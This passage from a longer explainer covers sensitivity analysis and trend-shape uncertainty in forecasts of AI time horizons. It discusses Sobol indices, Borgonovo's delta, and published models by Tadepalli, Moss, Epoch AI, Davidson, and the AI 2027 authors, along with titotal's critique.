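The ranking of the inputs can also change with the distance to the threshold, because an error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling. Suppose the current horizon is 10 hours but typically off by one doubling, and the doubling time averages 4 months but is typically off by 0.8 months. If the threshold is 160 hours, the current horizon accounts for 60% of the variance in the crossing date and the doubling time for 38%. If the threshold is 250,000 hours, the current horizon accounts for 10% and the doubling time for 89%.

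The two indices also have different uses. The first-order index helps forecasters choose which inputs to study further, a use Saltelli and colleagues describe. The total index helps them find inputs they can fix at one value without much effect on the result. Such an input needs a total index near zero, and a first-order index near zero isn't enough. Puy and colleagues illustrate this with a standard test function in which one input has no first-order effect but still changes the result by interacting with another.

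### Estimating the indices by sampling

The formulas seem to require a separate simulation for every possible value of every input. Sobol′ found a cheaper way, which reuses values from one draw in another. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) calls it the pick-freeze scheme. For a model with k inputs, one common version goes as follows:

1. Draw a table A of N random sets of inputs, and a second, independent table B of the same size.
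2. For each input, make a copy of A and replace that input's column with the column from B. Call this the hybrid table for that input.
3. Run the model on every row of every table, which takes N × (k + 2) runs.
4. Estimate the total index of each input as the average of (result from A − result from hybrid)², divided by twice the variance.
5. Estimate its first-order index as 1 minus the average of (result from B − result from hybrid)², divided by twice the variance.

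Suppose a row of A has 3 doublings remaining, a past doubling time of 3 months and a change of pace of 0.9. AI crosses after 8.1 months, so the answer to the 9-month question is yes. The same row of B has 5 doublings, 4.5 months and 1.1, which gives 24.8 months and a no. The hybrid row for doublings remaining takes the 5 from B and keeps the 3 months and 0.9 from A, which gives 13.5 months and a no. The answer changes between A and the hybrid, which differ only in the doublings remaining, so this row adds to that input's total index.

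Across many rows, two unrelated draws give different answers to the 9-month question 23.2% of the time. Draws that differ in only one input disagree 14.0% of the time, so the total index is 14.0/23.2, or 60%. Draws that share only one input disagree 19.4% of the time, so the first-order index is 1 − 19.4/23.2, or 16%.

The formulas in steps 4 and 5 come from the statistician Jansen, and *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) calls his estimator current best practice. Three inputs and 10,000 rows require 50,000 runs, which take little time with a formula this simple. For slow models, analysts often fit a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) did this for a ten-input model of the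 strength of metals. Their emulator needed 1,000 runs to match the indices that another method obtained from two million.

### Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion

In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used Sobol indices in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to study the yes/no question of whether AI research could keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. He calls such acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion.

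In his model, AI feeds back into AI research in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power gets spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

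efficiency return = efficiency growth / labour growth

capability return = k × s × horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × labour growth)

The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of research effort raises efficiency by more than enough to support the next doubling. The capability return is the same measure applied to the amount of research that would be possible if human tasks were the only limit.

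Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so he needs to know how much research work lies in long tasks, which the parameter k describes. At his central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The model allows no growth in computing power, so it also needs s, the share of horizon growth that comes from better software. The parameter σ measures how easily more output on some tasks makes up for less on others.

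| Input | Central value | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Labour growth | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

The growth rates are in natural-log units per year, so a rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year. At the central values, the efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45.

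Tadepalli then draws all six inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency return exceeds 1 in 56% of draws and the capability return in 85%. Both exceed 1 in 49% of draws, only the capability return does in 37%, and only the efficiency return does in 7%. The median capability return falls to 2.01 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them.

He draws the inputs independently, but the two returns are still correlated because both are divided by labour growth, so a draw with slow labour growth raises both. If the returns were independent, both would exceed 1 in about 48% of draws (56% × 85%), so the correlation adds only about one percentage point.

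Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. When the draws are ranked by efficiency growth, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency growth would help most in determining whether an explosion will occur.

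Subtracting the 45% and 24% leaves 31% of the variance, which comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. Efficiency growth therefore has a total index of 76%, and the other five inputs have a joint total index of 55%. Efficiency growth still matters more than the other inputs combined, but the ratio is smaller than it is for the first-order indices.

Horizon growth, the input that METR has worked hardest to measure, has an index of about zero because its range is narrow and the capability return usually exceeds 1 anyway. The doubling time may still matter for forecasting when AI will reach a one-month horizon, which is a separate question.

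Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### A measure based on the whole distribution

Variance is a poor summary of a very lopsided result. If the trend's slope could be arbitrarily close to zero, the crossing date has no finite variance, so its Sobol indices don't exist. Sobol indices can still be calculated for whether the threshold is crossed by a given deadline, because the variance of a yes/no outcome is at most 0.25.

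Borgonovo's delta index avoids the variance altogether. To calculate it, the forecaster compares the distribution of the result when all the inputs vary with its distribution when one input has a known value. Half the area between the two curves measures how far the distribution moved, and averaging over the possible values of the input gives the index:

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the probability density of the result. *Interactive Visual Analysis of Spatial Sensitivities* (2024), which applies the index to simulation models, notes that the index always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when knowing the input gives no information about the result.

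In the three-input case, each input has a delta of about 0.22, whether the result is the crossing time in months or its logarithm. Changing the scale transforms the two distributions that delta compares in the same way, so their overlap stays the same. The three deltas add up to about 0.67 rather than 1, even on the logarithmic scale where there are no interactions, so they aren't shares of a total.

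*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the index to results that aren't continuous. For a yes/no question, delta is how far learning the input moves the probability, on average. Learning one input moves the 13% chance of crossing within 9 months by about 10 percentage points on average, and learning all three moves it by 23 points, because the answer is then certain.

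In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI and other organisations applied the delta index to the risk of criminals and spies using AI for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. For each one, they multiply four factors to get the expected damage per year:

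- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

Experts estimate these four factors for attackers without AI, with the best AI available at the time, and with AI that can do all the selected benchmark tasks. Each simulated draw takes all four factors from one randomly chosen expert, which keeps the factors correlated. The delta index can be used with correlated inputs.

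Murray and colleagues find that knowing any one factor isn't enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and conclude that all four contribute similarly. The conclusion doesn't follow from that finding alone. If one factor had twice the log variance of each of the others, it would contribute 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk, so knowing it would still leave most of the uncertainty.

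They also ask which factors account for the change in risk when attackers get AI, as distinct from which factors make the estimate uncertain. No factor stands out across the nine scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker never contributes the most. They say their results are illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Correlated inputs and guessed ranges

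Standard Sobol indices assume independent inputs. If every pair of inputs in the three-input case has a correlation of 0.5, learning one input also gives information about the other two. Learning any one input then removes 67% of the variance of the logarithm of the crossing time, and the three shares add up to 200%. With a correlation of −0.3, learning any one input removes 13%, and the shares add up to 40%. That low total could be mistaken for a large interaction between the inputs, but there is none.

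Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way around this problem. An input's Shapley value is the extra variance explained by learning that input, averaged over every order in which the forecaster could learn the inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that these values always add up to the total variance, even when the inputs are correlated. In the three-input case, each input gets one third of the variance by symmetry, whatever the correlation or deadline. But a Shapley value no longer measures how much variance learning that one input would remove.

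Correlation could matter for Tadepalli's result as well. He draws the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but the quantities themselves may be related. If companies that hire researchers faster also improve efficiency faster, the ratio of the two rates varies less than his draws imply, and the efficiency return is less uncertain.

Every index also depends on the range the forecaster gives each input. Halving one input's log standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.15 in the three-input case cuts its share of the variance of the logarithm from 33% to 11%. An overconfident forecaster could therefore dismiss the input they understand least. Murray and colleagues face a version of this problem because a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for eight of their nine scenarios. In the one scenario that people also estimated, the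 simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones.

Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth may be too narrow. He combines four published estimates (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09) but sets the width of the range by averaging their individual error ranges, which leaves out how far apart the estimates are. His distribution puts 0.09 nearly six standard deviations below the median on the log scale, so values that low almost never occur.

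A program could instead pick one of the four estimates in each draw, using his weights, and then apply that estimate's own error range. In a rough calculation, the efficiency return still exceeds 1 in about 57% of draws, but efficiency growth explains about 75% of the variance in whether it does, up from about 65%. The wider range therefore strengthens his case for measuring efficiency growth.

An input can have a high index even if nobody can learn much more about it soon. In the three-input case, a forecaster can improve the estimate of the past doubling time by testing more models, but nobody can measure the future change of pace today. An input that the forecaster holds fixed has an index of zero, however uncertain it is. For example, the shape of the trend has an index of zero if every draw assumes steady exponential growth.

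## How much depends on the assumed shape of the trend?

Apart from a change of pace, the draws so far have assumed that the horizon grows exponentially, which is a straight line on a log scale. Varying the line's slope and height captures uncertainty about where the line lies, but not about whether the trend is a straight line. Uncertainty about a model's form, rather than its input values, is called structural uncertainty, and it is often larger than the uncertainty within any one curve.

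### Four shapes

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, a its value today, b its slope in doublings per month, and t the number of months from now.

| Shape | y after t months | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a + bt | Stays at 1/b |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | a + bt + ct², with c above 0 | Keeps shrinking but never reaches zero |
| Finite-time singularity | a + log(1 − t/T) / log(r), with r below 1 | Each doubling takes r times as long as the one before |
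| Saturating | log₂(K) − log₂(1 + 2^(−k(t − m))) | Grows without limit as the horizon nears its ceiling, K |

A finite-time singularity is an extreme kind of superexponential growth in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

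All four curves can start from the invented case's 10 hours and a doubling time of about 4 months.

| Shape | Months to 160 hours | Months to 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 16.0 | 58.4 |
| Quadratic, doubling time falls to 3 months within a year | 13.5 | 38.2 |
| Singularity, each doubling 10% shorter | 13.8 | 31.4 |
| Saturating, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 16.8 | Never |

The assumed shape of the trend greatly affects the forecast for the distant threshold but has little effect on the near one, 160 hours, unless the trend has a low ceiling. If the horizon levels off at 100 hours, for example, it never reaches either threshold.

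A ceiling is hard to detect in past data. A saturating curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% lower, or 0.15 doublings, which is small compared with the 0.6 doublings by which the nine models in the invented case scatter around their line. The gap reaches a full doubling only at half the ceiling, the inflection point where growth in hours per month begins to slow.

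Nine models are also too few to determine the curvature in the other direction. If the forecaster adds a ct² term to the fit, the standard error of c is about 0.0038. A curve with c one standard error above zero crosses 160 hours about 10 months after the last release, while one with c one standard error below zero peaks at about 25 hours and never reaches the threshold. Both curves fit the nine models almost as well as the straight line does.

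### Four curves on METR's data

The same thing happens with real data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, fits four shapes to METR's results on AIs released up to December 2025: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law (which can bend either way) and a saturating curve. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts with the forecaster's beliefs before seeing the data (the prior distribution) and updates them using the data.

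Moss scored the four fits on how well each predicts an observation when fitted without it. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, which he considers too little to choose between the fits, but their forecast dates differ much more.

| Shape | One month: mean | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 to Oct 2033 |
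| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 to Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. For the 125-year threshold, the means for the line and the quadratic are 31 months apart, and their intervals are 28 and 44 months wide. Each mean lies outside the other curve's interval. A forecaster who fitted only the line would assign almost no probability to the date the quadratic makes most likely.

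Moss warns that even these intervals are too narrow, because he treats the human task times as exact. He also tried a trend with a finite-time singularity, but the resulting distribution for its date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about whether or when a singularity would come.

Moss's power-law fit rules out growth slower than exponential, at least within that family of curves. But most of the AIs in his main data set are recent, and Thomas Kwa of METR commented that the record goes back to 2019. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole record best. When Moss refitted all four curves to the longer record, their scores were even closer, within about 3 points, but none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the data before mid-2024.

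METR's staff disagreed more strongly with a different claim in the post, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For the newest AI in the data they discussed, Moss's 80% horizon on a randomly chosen task was about 5 minutes, while METR's was 42. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built his own Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AIs. He suspected that Moss had mistaken noise in experts' time estimates for real variation in difficulty. Settling this dispute would change the height of the curve, which would shift all the dates together but wouldn't help in choosing a shape.

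### Testing curves on later data

Moss's score checks whether a curve can fill a gap in the record, but a forecast has the harder task of extending the record. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an April report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests how well eight curves do this. It fits each curve to the earliest data, measures how far the curve misses the later results, adds one more observation to the fit, and repeats. The main test is the typical error over the following six months.

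The eight curves include a straight line, a quadratic and a finite-time singularity, but none that levels off at a ceiling. Two others allow a sudden change. One is a line with a single bend, and the other has separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models.

Epoch AI ran the test on four measures. Progress has sped up since 2023 on three of them: METR's 50% horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Those puzzles allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and the record before reasoning models covers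 only about a year, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate because, on each measure, several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. It identified these curves by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and keeping any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of the trials. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

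Forecasts depend on whether the trend has a kink or a steady bend, though both look like acceleration in past data. If reasoning models moved AI onto a steeper straight line, the new doubling time may continue, whereas under quadratic growth it will keep shrinking. Fitting a quadratic to data with one kink therefore predicts further acceleration that may never come. Epoch's test favours the kink for forecasts over the next six months, but it covers no more than a year ahead, and the crossing in the invented example is 16 months away.

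The three measures that sped up also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train AIs on the results. Progress on work that is harder to check may have continued at its old pace.

### Shapes that come from the measure

Changing the definition of the horizon can also change the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the success rate the AI has to beat drops as tasks get longer. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It could also become infinite, because an AI whose success rate falls more slowly than people's could stay more reliable than them at every longer task length. The same AI's 50% horizon could still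 be finite.

An infinite horizon of this kind wouldn't mean infinite ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for studying explosive growth, because they can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing so. It also argues that growth can be superexponential without reaching a singularity, and that this is much more likely in a realistic model of AIs improving their successors. A singularity requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, which matters more than making each round more productive.

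A large change in speed can matter as much as a change in shape. In the paper's example, AI research progresses ten times as fast and the curve keeps its shape. In the invented case, the same speed-up would bring the crossing forward from 16 months to about 7 weeks, with growth still exponential.

So far, the straight line doesn't seem to result from measuring tasks in human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability on a scale that doesn't use hours, then stretched the scale to match METR's plot as closely as possible. The two sets of points were almost identical, with a squared correlation of 0.996. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this could change on longer tasks.

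### Is the curve about to bend?

Some researchers think growth is already slowing. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which first appeared in February 2026, fits a saturating curve to METR's data and finds that its inflection point has already passed. If so, the horizon is more than halfway to its ceiling, so it can't double again. In the invented case, the ceiling would be below 20 hours and the horizon would never reach 160 hours.

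METR had fitted similar curves and put the inflection far in the future. The fitting method probably explains part of the difference. The paper fits its saturating curve by minimizing squared errors in hours, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Missing by 50% means an error of 2.5 hours for an AI with a 5-hour horizon, but only 3 minutes for one with a 6-minute horizon. Squaring makes the first error count 2,500 times as much, so the last few AIs determine where the curve bends.

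The paper also has a second model, which splits capability into a base part and a reasoning part and multiplies them. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The researchers checked both models only on the data they had fitted, and they concede that multiplying the two parts needs much more validation. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a forecast of their own.

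In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the paper's curve was too low for the next AI released. He agrees that every exponential must end, but says that people often announce the end too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar installation.

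One AI above the curve is weak evidence, since AIs scatter around any trend. It also can't test the two-part model, whose forecast hadn't yet diverged from the exponential. METR's November 2026 update, which reportedly found some capabilities still improving exponentially, is better evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though only for those capabilities. Alexander chose his examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. He does give one example of a trend that stopped, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since.

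*Large language models are not improving exponentially* raises a more basic objection, that an exponential fitted to benchmark scores shouldn't be taken seriously because the scores can't exceed 100%. This is right for percentages, but a time horizon has no such maximum, which is one reason forecasters prefer it. Any ceiling on time horizons would have to come from the AIs or from the tasks METR can build.

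For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which a process that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. If the trend is A years old, the chance that it survives another t years is

A / (A + t)

He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so A is 7 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance is 16% for the 16 months in the invented case and 41% for the 58 months needed to reach 250,000 hours.

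The answer depends heavily on A, the trend's age. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models, it is only about two years old, and the chance that it ends within 16 months is 40%. Lindy's law also doesn't predict whether the trend will end by speeding up or slowing down.

### Drawing the shape first

A Monte Carlo program can include structural uncertainty by treating the shape as one more input. Each draw then has these steps:

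1. Pick a shape at random, using weights that reflect how plausible the forecaster finds each one.
2. Draw that shape's parameters, such as its slope, height and ceiling.
3. Compute the crossing date, or record "never" if the curve levels off below the threshold.

The result is a mixture of the separate forecasts. Suppose the program makes N draws and gives shape i the weight wᵢ. About wᵢN draws use that shape, and a share Pᵢ of them cross by the deadline. Adding up the crossings and dividing by N gives

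chance of crossing by the deadline = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

In the invented case, suppose the nine-model line describes the past, and future growth could take one of three paths. It could stay exponential, speed up with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, or level off at 100 hours. The slope and height vary as before.

| | Within 12 months | Within 18 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
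| Exponential | 6% | 73% | 98% |
| Speeding up | 21% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Levelling off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 9% | 65% | 79% |
| Weights of 20%, 70% and 10% | 16% | 80% | 90% |
| Weights of 20%, 10% and 70% | 3% | 24% | 30% |

With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% on the three trend shapes, the median time to crossing is about 16 months, the same as for the exponential alone. But one draw in five never crosses, so the chance of crossing can't exceed 80% however long the company waits, and the 90th percentile is "never". Reporting only the median would hide this difference.

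The trend's shape now has a sensitivity index, like any other input. With the same weights, learning the shape would remove about half of the variance in whether the trend line crosses the threshold within 18 months.

The program has to average the shapes' probabilities, not their percentiles. Averaging each shape's 90th percentile doesn't give the 90th percentile of the mixture, and here one of the three shapes has no 90th percentile. Means can be averaged if every shape has one. For the date when AI reaches 125 years at 80% success on randomly chosen tasks, Moss weights the quadratic (December 2030) and the power law (September 2031) equally and gets a mean of about April 2031. Weighting those two and the straight line (August 2034) equally would make the mean more than a year later.

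### Where the weights come from

Ideally, the data would set the weights. In a Bayesian calculation, each shape's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the data under that shape. If one shape makes the data twice as probable as another does, its weight relative to the other doubles. But Moss writes of choosing between shapes, "Your priors rule here." If several shapes explain the data about equally well, their weights relative to each other barely change.

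Stacking is another way to get weights from data. The forecaster chooses the weights that make the mixture best at predicting observations left out of the fit. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, extended Moss's model to include errors in the human times and used stacking to compare a straight line with a line that bends once. The bend came in early 2024, and the bent line got 64% of the weight. Since the two fitted almost equally well, he called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

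Stacking chooses the mixture of curves that best predicts left-out observations, so a 64% weight on a bent trend is not a 64% probability that the trend bent. If the curves agree about the past, almost any weights give a similar score. A curve that predicts past data well may also fail beyond them. For example, a saturating curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be practically indistinguishable from an exponential at 10 hours, so no scoring method could choose between them.

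The rest has to come from arguments about what drives the trend. Growth in computing power and spending affects how long the present pace can last, and AI's contribution to AI research affects whether it will speed up. Alexander says anyone predicting an end to the trend should either model these causes or start from Lindy's law. The same applies to anyone predicting acceleration. The AI Futures Project, for example, allows for superexponential growth in its models mainly because of arguments about these causes.

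In the invented case, moving 10 points of weight from the exponential to the levelling-off curve lowers the chance of crossing within 18 months by about 7 points. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement could still be 50 points apart if they weight the curves differently enough. Publishing the result for each shape next to the weights lets readers apply their own weights and see whether forecasters disagree about the evidence or about the future of the trend.

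## How do full models of AI timelines handle uncertain inputs?

Published models of AI timelines apply the last section's method to real inputs instead of invented ones. Most also simulate a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Simulating the loop requires extra inputs, most of which nobody has measured well.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an early model of this kind in 2023. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Davidson first estimated how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do almost everything people can, starting from comparisons with the human brain. He then simulated progress from an AI that can do 20% of research tasks to one that can do them all. With his own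 settings, the simulation reached that point around 2040.

The Monte Carlo version used 10,000 samples. Epoch AI also reported which parameters mattered most, but called that analysis superficial.

Computing power and software have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. The Project kept his feedback loop for its own models but replaced the brain comparison with METR's time horizons.

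### The forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the timelines forecast behind it. Their threshold is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

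They built two models. The simpler one extends METR's trend in the horizon at 80% success, using these inputs:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes, fixed | 15 minutes, fixed |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Exponential, superexponential, subexponential | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
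| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal AIs over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Speed-up of software research from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

The figures in brackets are 80% intervals of lognormal distributions, and a year means 2,000 working hours. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that Lifland's 1,200-year figure reflects his doubt that METR's tasks represent real work well. On that view, an AI might need a very long horizon on METR's scale to handle a real project lasting a few months.

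Each draw goes through five steps:

1. Draw the horizon needed and count the doublings from 15 minutes.
2. Draw the doubling time and the shape, and add up the time for all the doublings. In the superexponential case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case 10% more.
3. Add the extra time for speed and cost.
4. Convert the total, which is in months of progress at the 2024 pace, into calendar months. Research speeds up as AI approaches the threshold, so later months of progress take less time.
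5. Subtract the lead of internal AIs, because the trend comes from public ones.

At the central values, step 2 alone gives:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| Exponential | 73 months | 45 months |
| Superexponential | 37 months | 29 months |
| Subexponential | 168 months | 71 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic give exponential and superexponential growth almost the same weights. Lifland's threshold is much further away, so the choice between the two moves Lifland's date by three years and Jurkovic's by a little over one. The weights therefore matter far more in Lifland's forecast.

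The second model, which Lifland trusts more, starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. It then adds the time to cross the seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. It samples the gap sizes with a positive correlation, on the grounds that if one ability is hard for AI to acquire, the others probably are too.

Without that correlation, the total would vary too little. Suppose seven gaps each have a standard deviation of 6 months. Their total has a standard deviation of 16 months if the gaps are independent, 32 months if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 42 months if they are perfectly correlated.

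Lifland's lognormal distribution for the time AI needs to learn to work without outside feedback has a median of 6 months, but its 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months, which implies a mean of about 21 months. When a program adds several such gaps, the median total is longer than the sum of their medians unless the gaps are perfectly rank-correlated.

### Medians and ranges

Lifland's results changed within weeks:

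| Model | April 2025 median (80% interval) | May 2025 median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |

In the April version of the second model, the AI Futures Project gives medians of October 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. The year in the scenario's title was the single most likely year, which comes well before the median because these distributions have long right tails. Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030, after he allowed for factors outside both models.

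The May revision came mostly from criticisms by a reader, Peter Johnson. Lifland reran the program with 5,000 simulations for each change to see how far the median moved:

| Change | Time horizons | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Account better for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
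| Make software's share of progress uncertain | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raise software's share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Revise the growth of research staff | None | 4 months later |
| Revise the growth of computing power | None | 2 months later |
| Make the 10% rate of shortening uncertain | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes | 18 months later | 15 months later |

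The separate effects add up to 21 and 13 months. Lifland attributes the mismatch to sampling noise of a month or two in each median, though interactions between the changes could also contribute.

The biggest shift came from correcting an equation. In the April version, if AI doubled the effective amount of software research, software progress ran twice as fast indefinitely. The May version assumes that each doubling of cumulative research brings the same amount of progress, so constant effort yields less and less progress over time. Every April draw used the old equation, so the April intervals couldn't include uncertainty about the equation itself.

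Lifland also tested the models without the superexponential trend, without the speed-up from AI doing research, and without either. Removing the research speed-up from the April version of his preferred model delays his median by about four years.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of both models after reading the write-up and the roughly 300 lines of code. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding errors, then replied at length later that year.

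titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. It has a finite-time singularity, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, not as time passes, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should be at a much slower point on the same curve. This defends the curve at its real starting point. It also means that a program that samples both the current horizon and the current doubling time should correlate them, so that longer horizons tend to go with shorter doubling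 times.

titotal also found little reason to choose this particular curve. One of the original arguments was that companies now release AIs sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make past progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that planning skills learned on month-long tasks carry over to longer ones. titotal doubted it, because an amateur can get through a week's work with tutorials, while a year's work takes real experience and offers far fewer examples for an AI to learn from.

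The response has two arguments for superexponential growth. First, an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon measured against humans, so the trend must become superexponential if such an AI is possible with finite effective compute. Second, planning and error correction account for more of the difficulty of longer tasks, and an AI that learns these skills can reuse them at every length. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the original 45% weight on superexponential growth was too low.

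The infinite-horizon argument supports eventual acceleration but doesn't establish that it has begun. Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings, then found that the implied curve sped up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He expects substantial acceleration only at horizons of weeks to months. This expectation fits the May version better, where growth is superexponential from the start in 25% of draws and may become so later in most of the others.

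### Inputs without a range

titotal objected that the April model gave no range to the 10% figure, one of its most influential numbers, or to the 15-minute starting horizon. The first omission matters more. At Lifland's other central values, the superexponential case takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if it is 10% shorter, and 28 months if it is 15% shorter.

The May version drew the rate at random, which moved the median by only a month. But the median can barely move even when the chances of very early and very late dates change. Comparing the chance of crossing by the end of 2026 would have been a better test of the random draw's effect.

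Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that using a range for the starting horizon would change little. They are probably right, because a factor-of-two error in it adds or removes one doubling, or 4.5 months at the central pace. By contrast, under exponential growth, the time to the threshold ranges from 41 to 147 months across Lifland's 80% interval for the doubling time.

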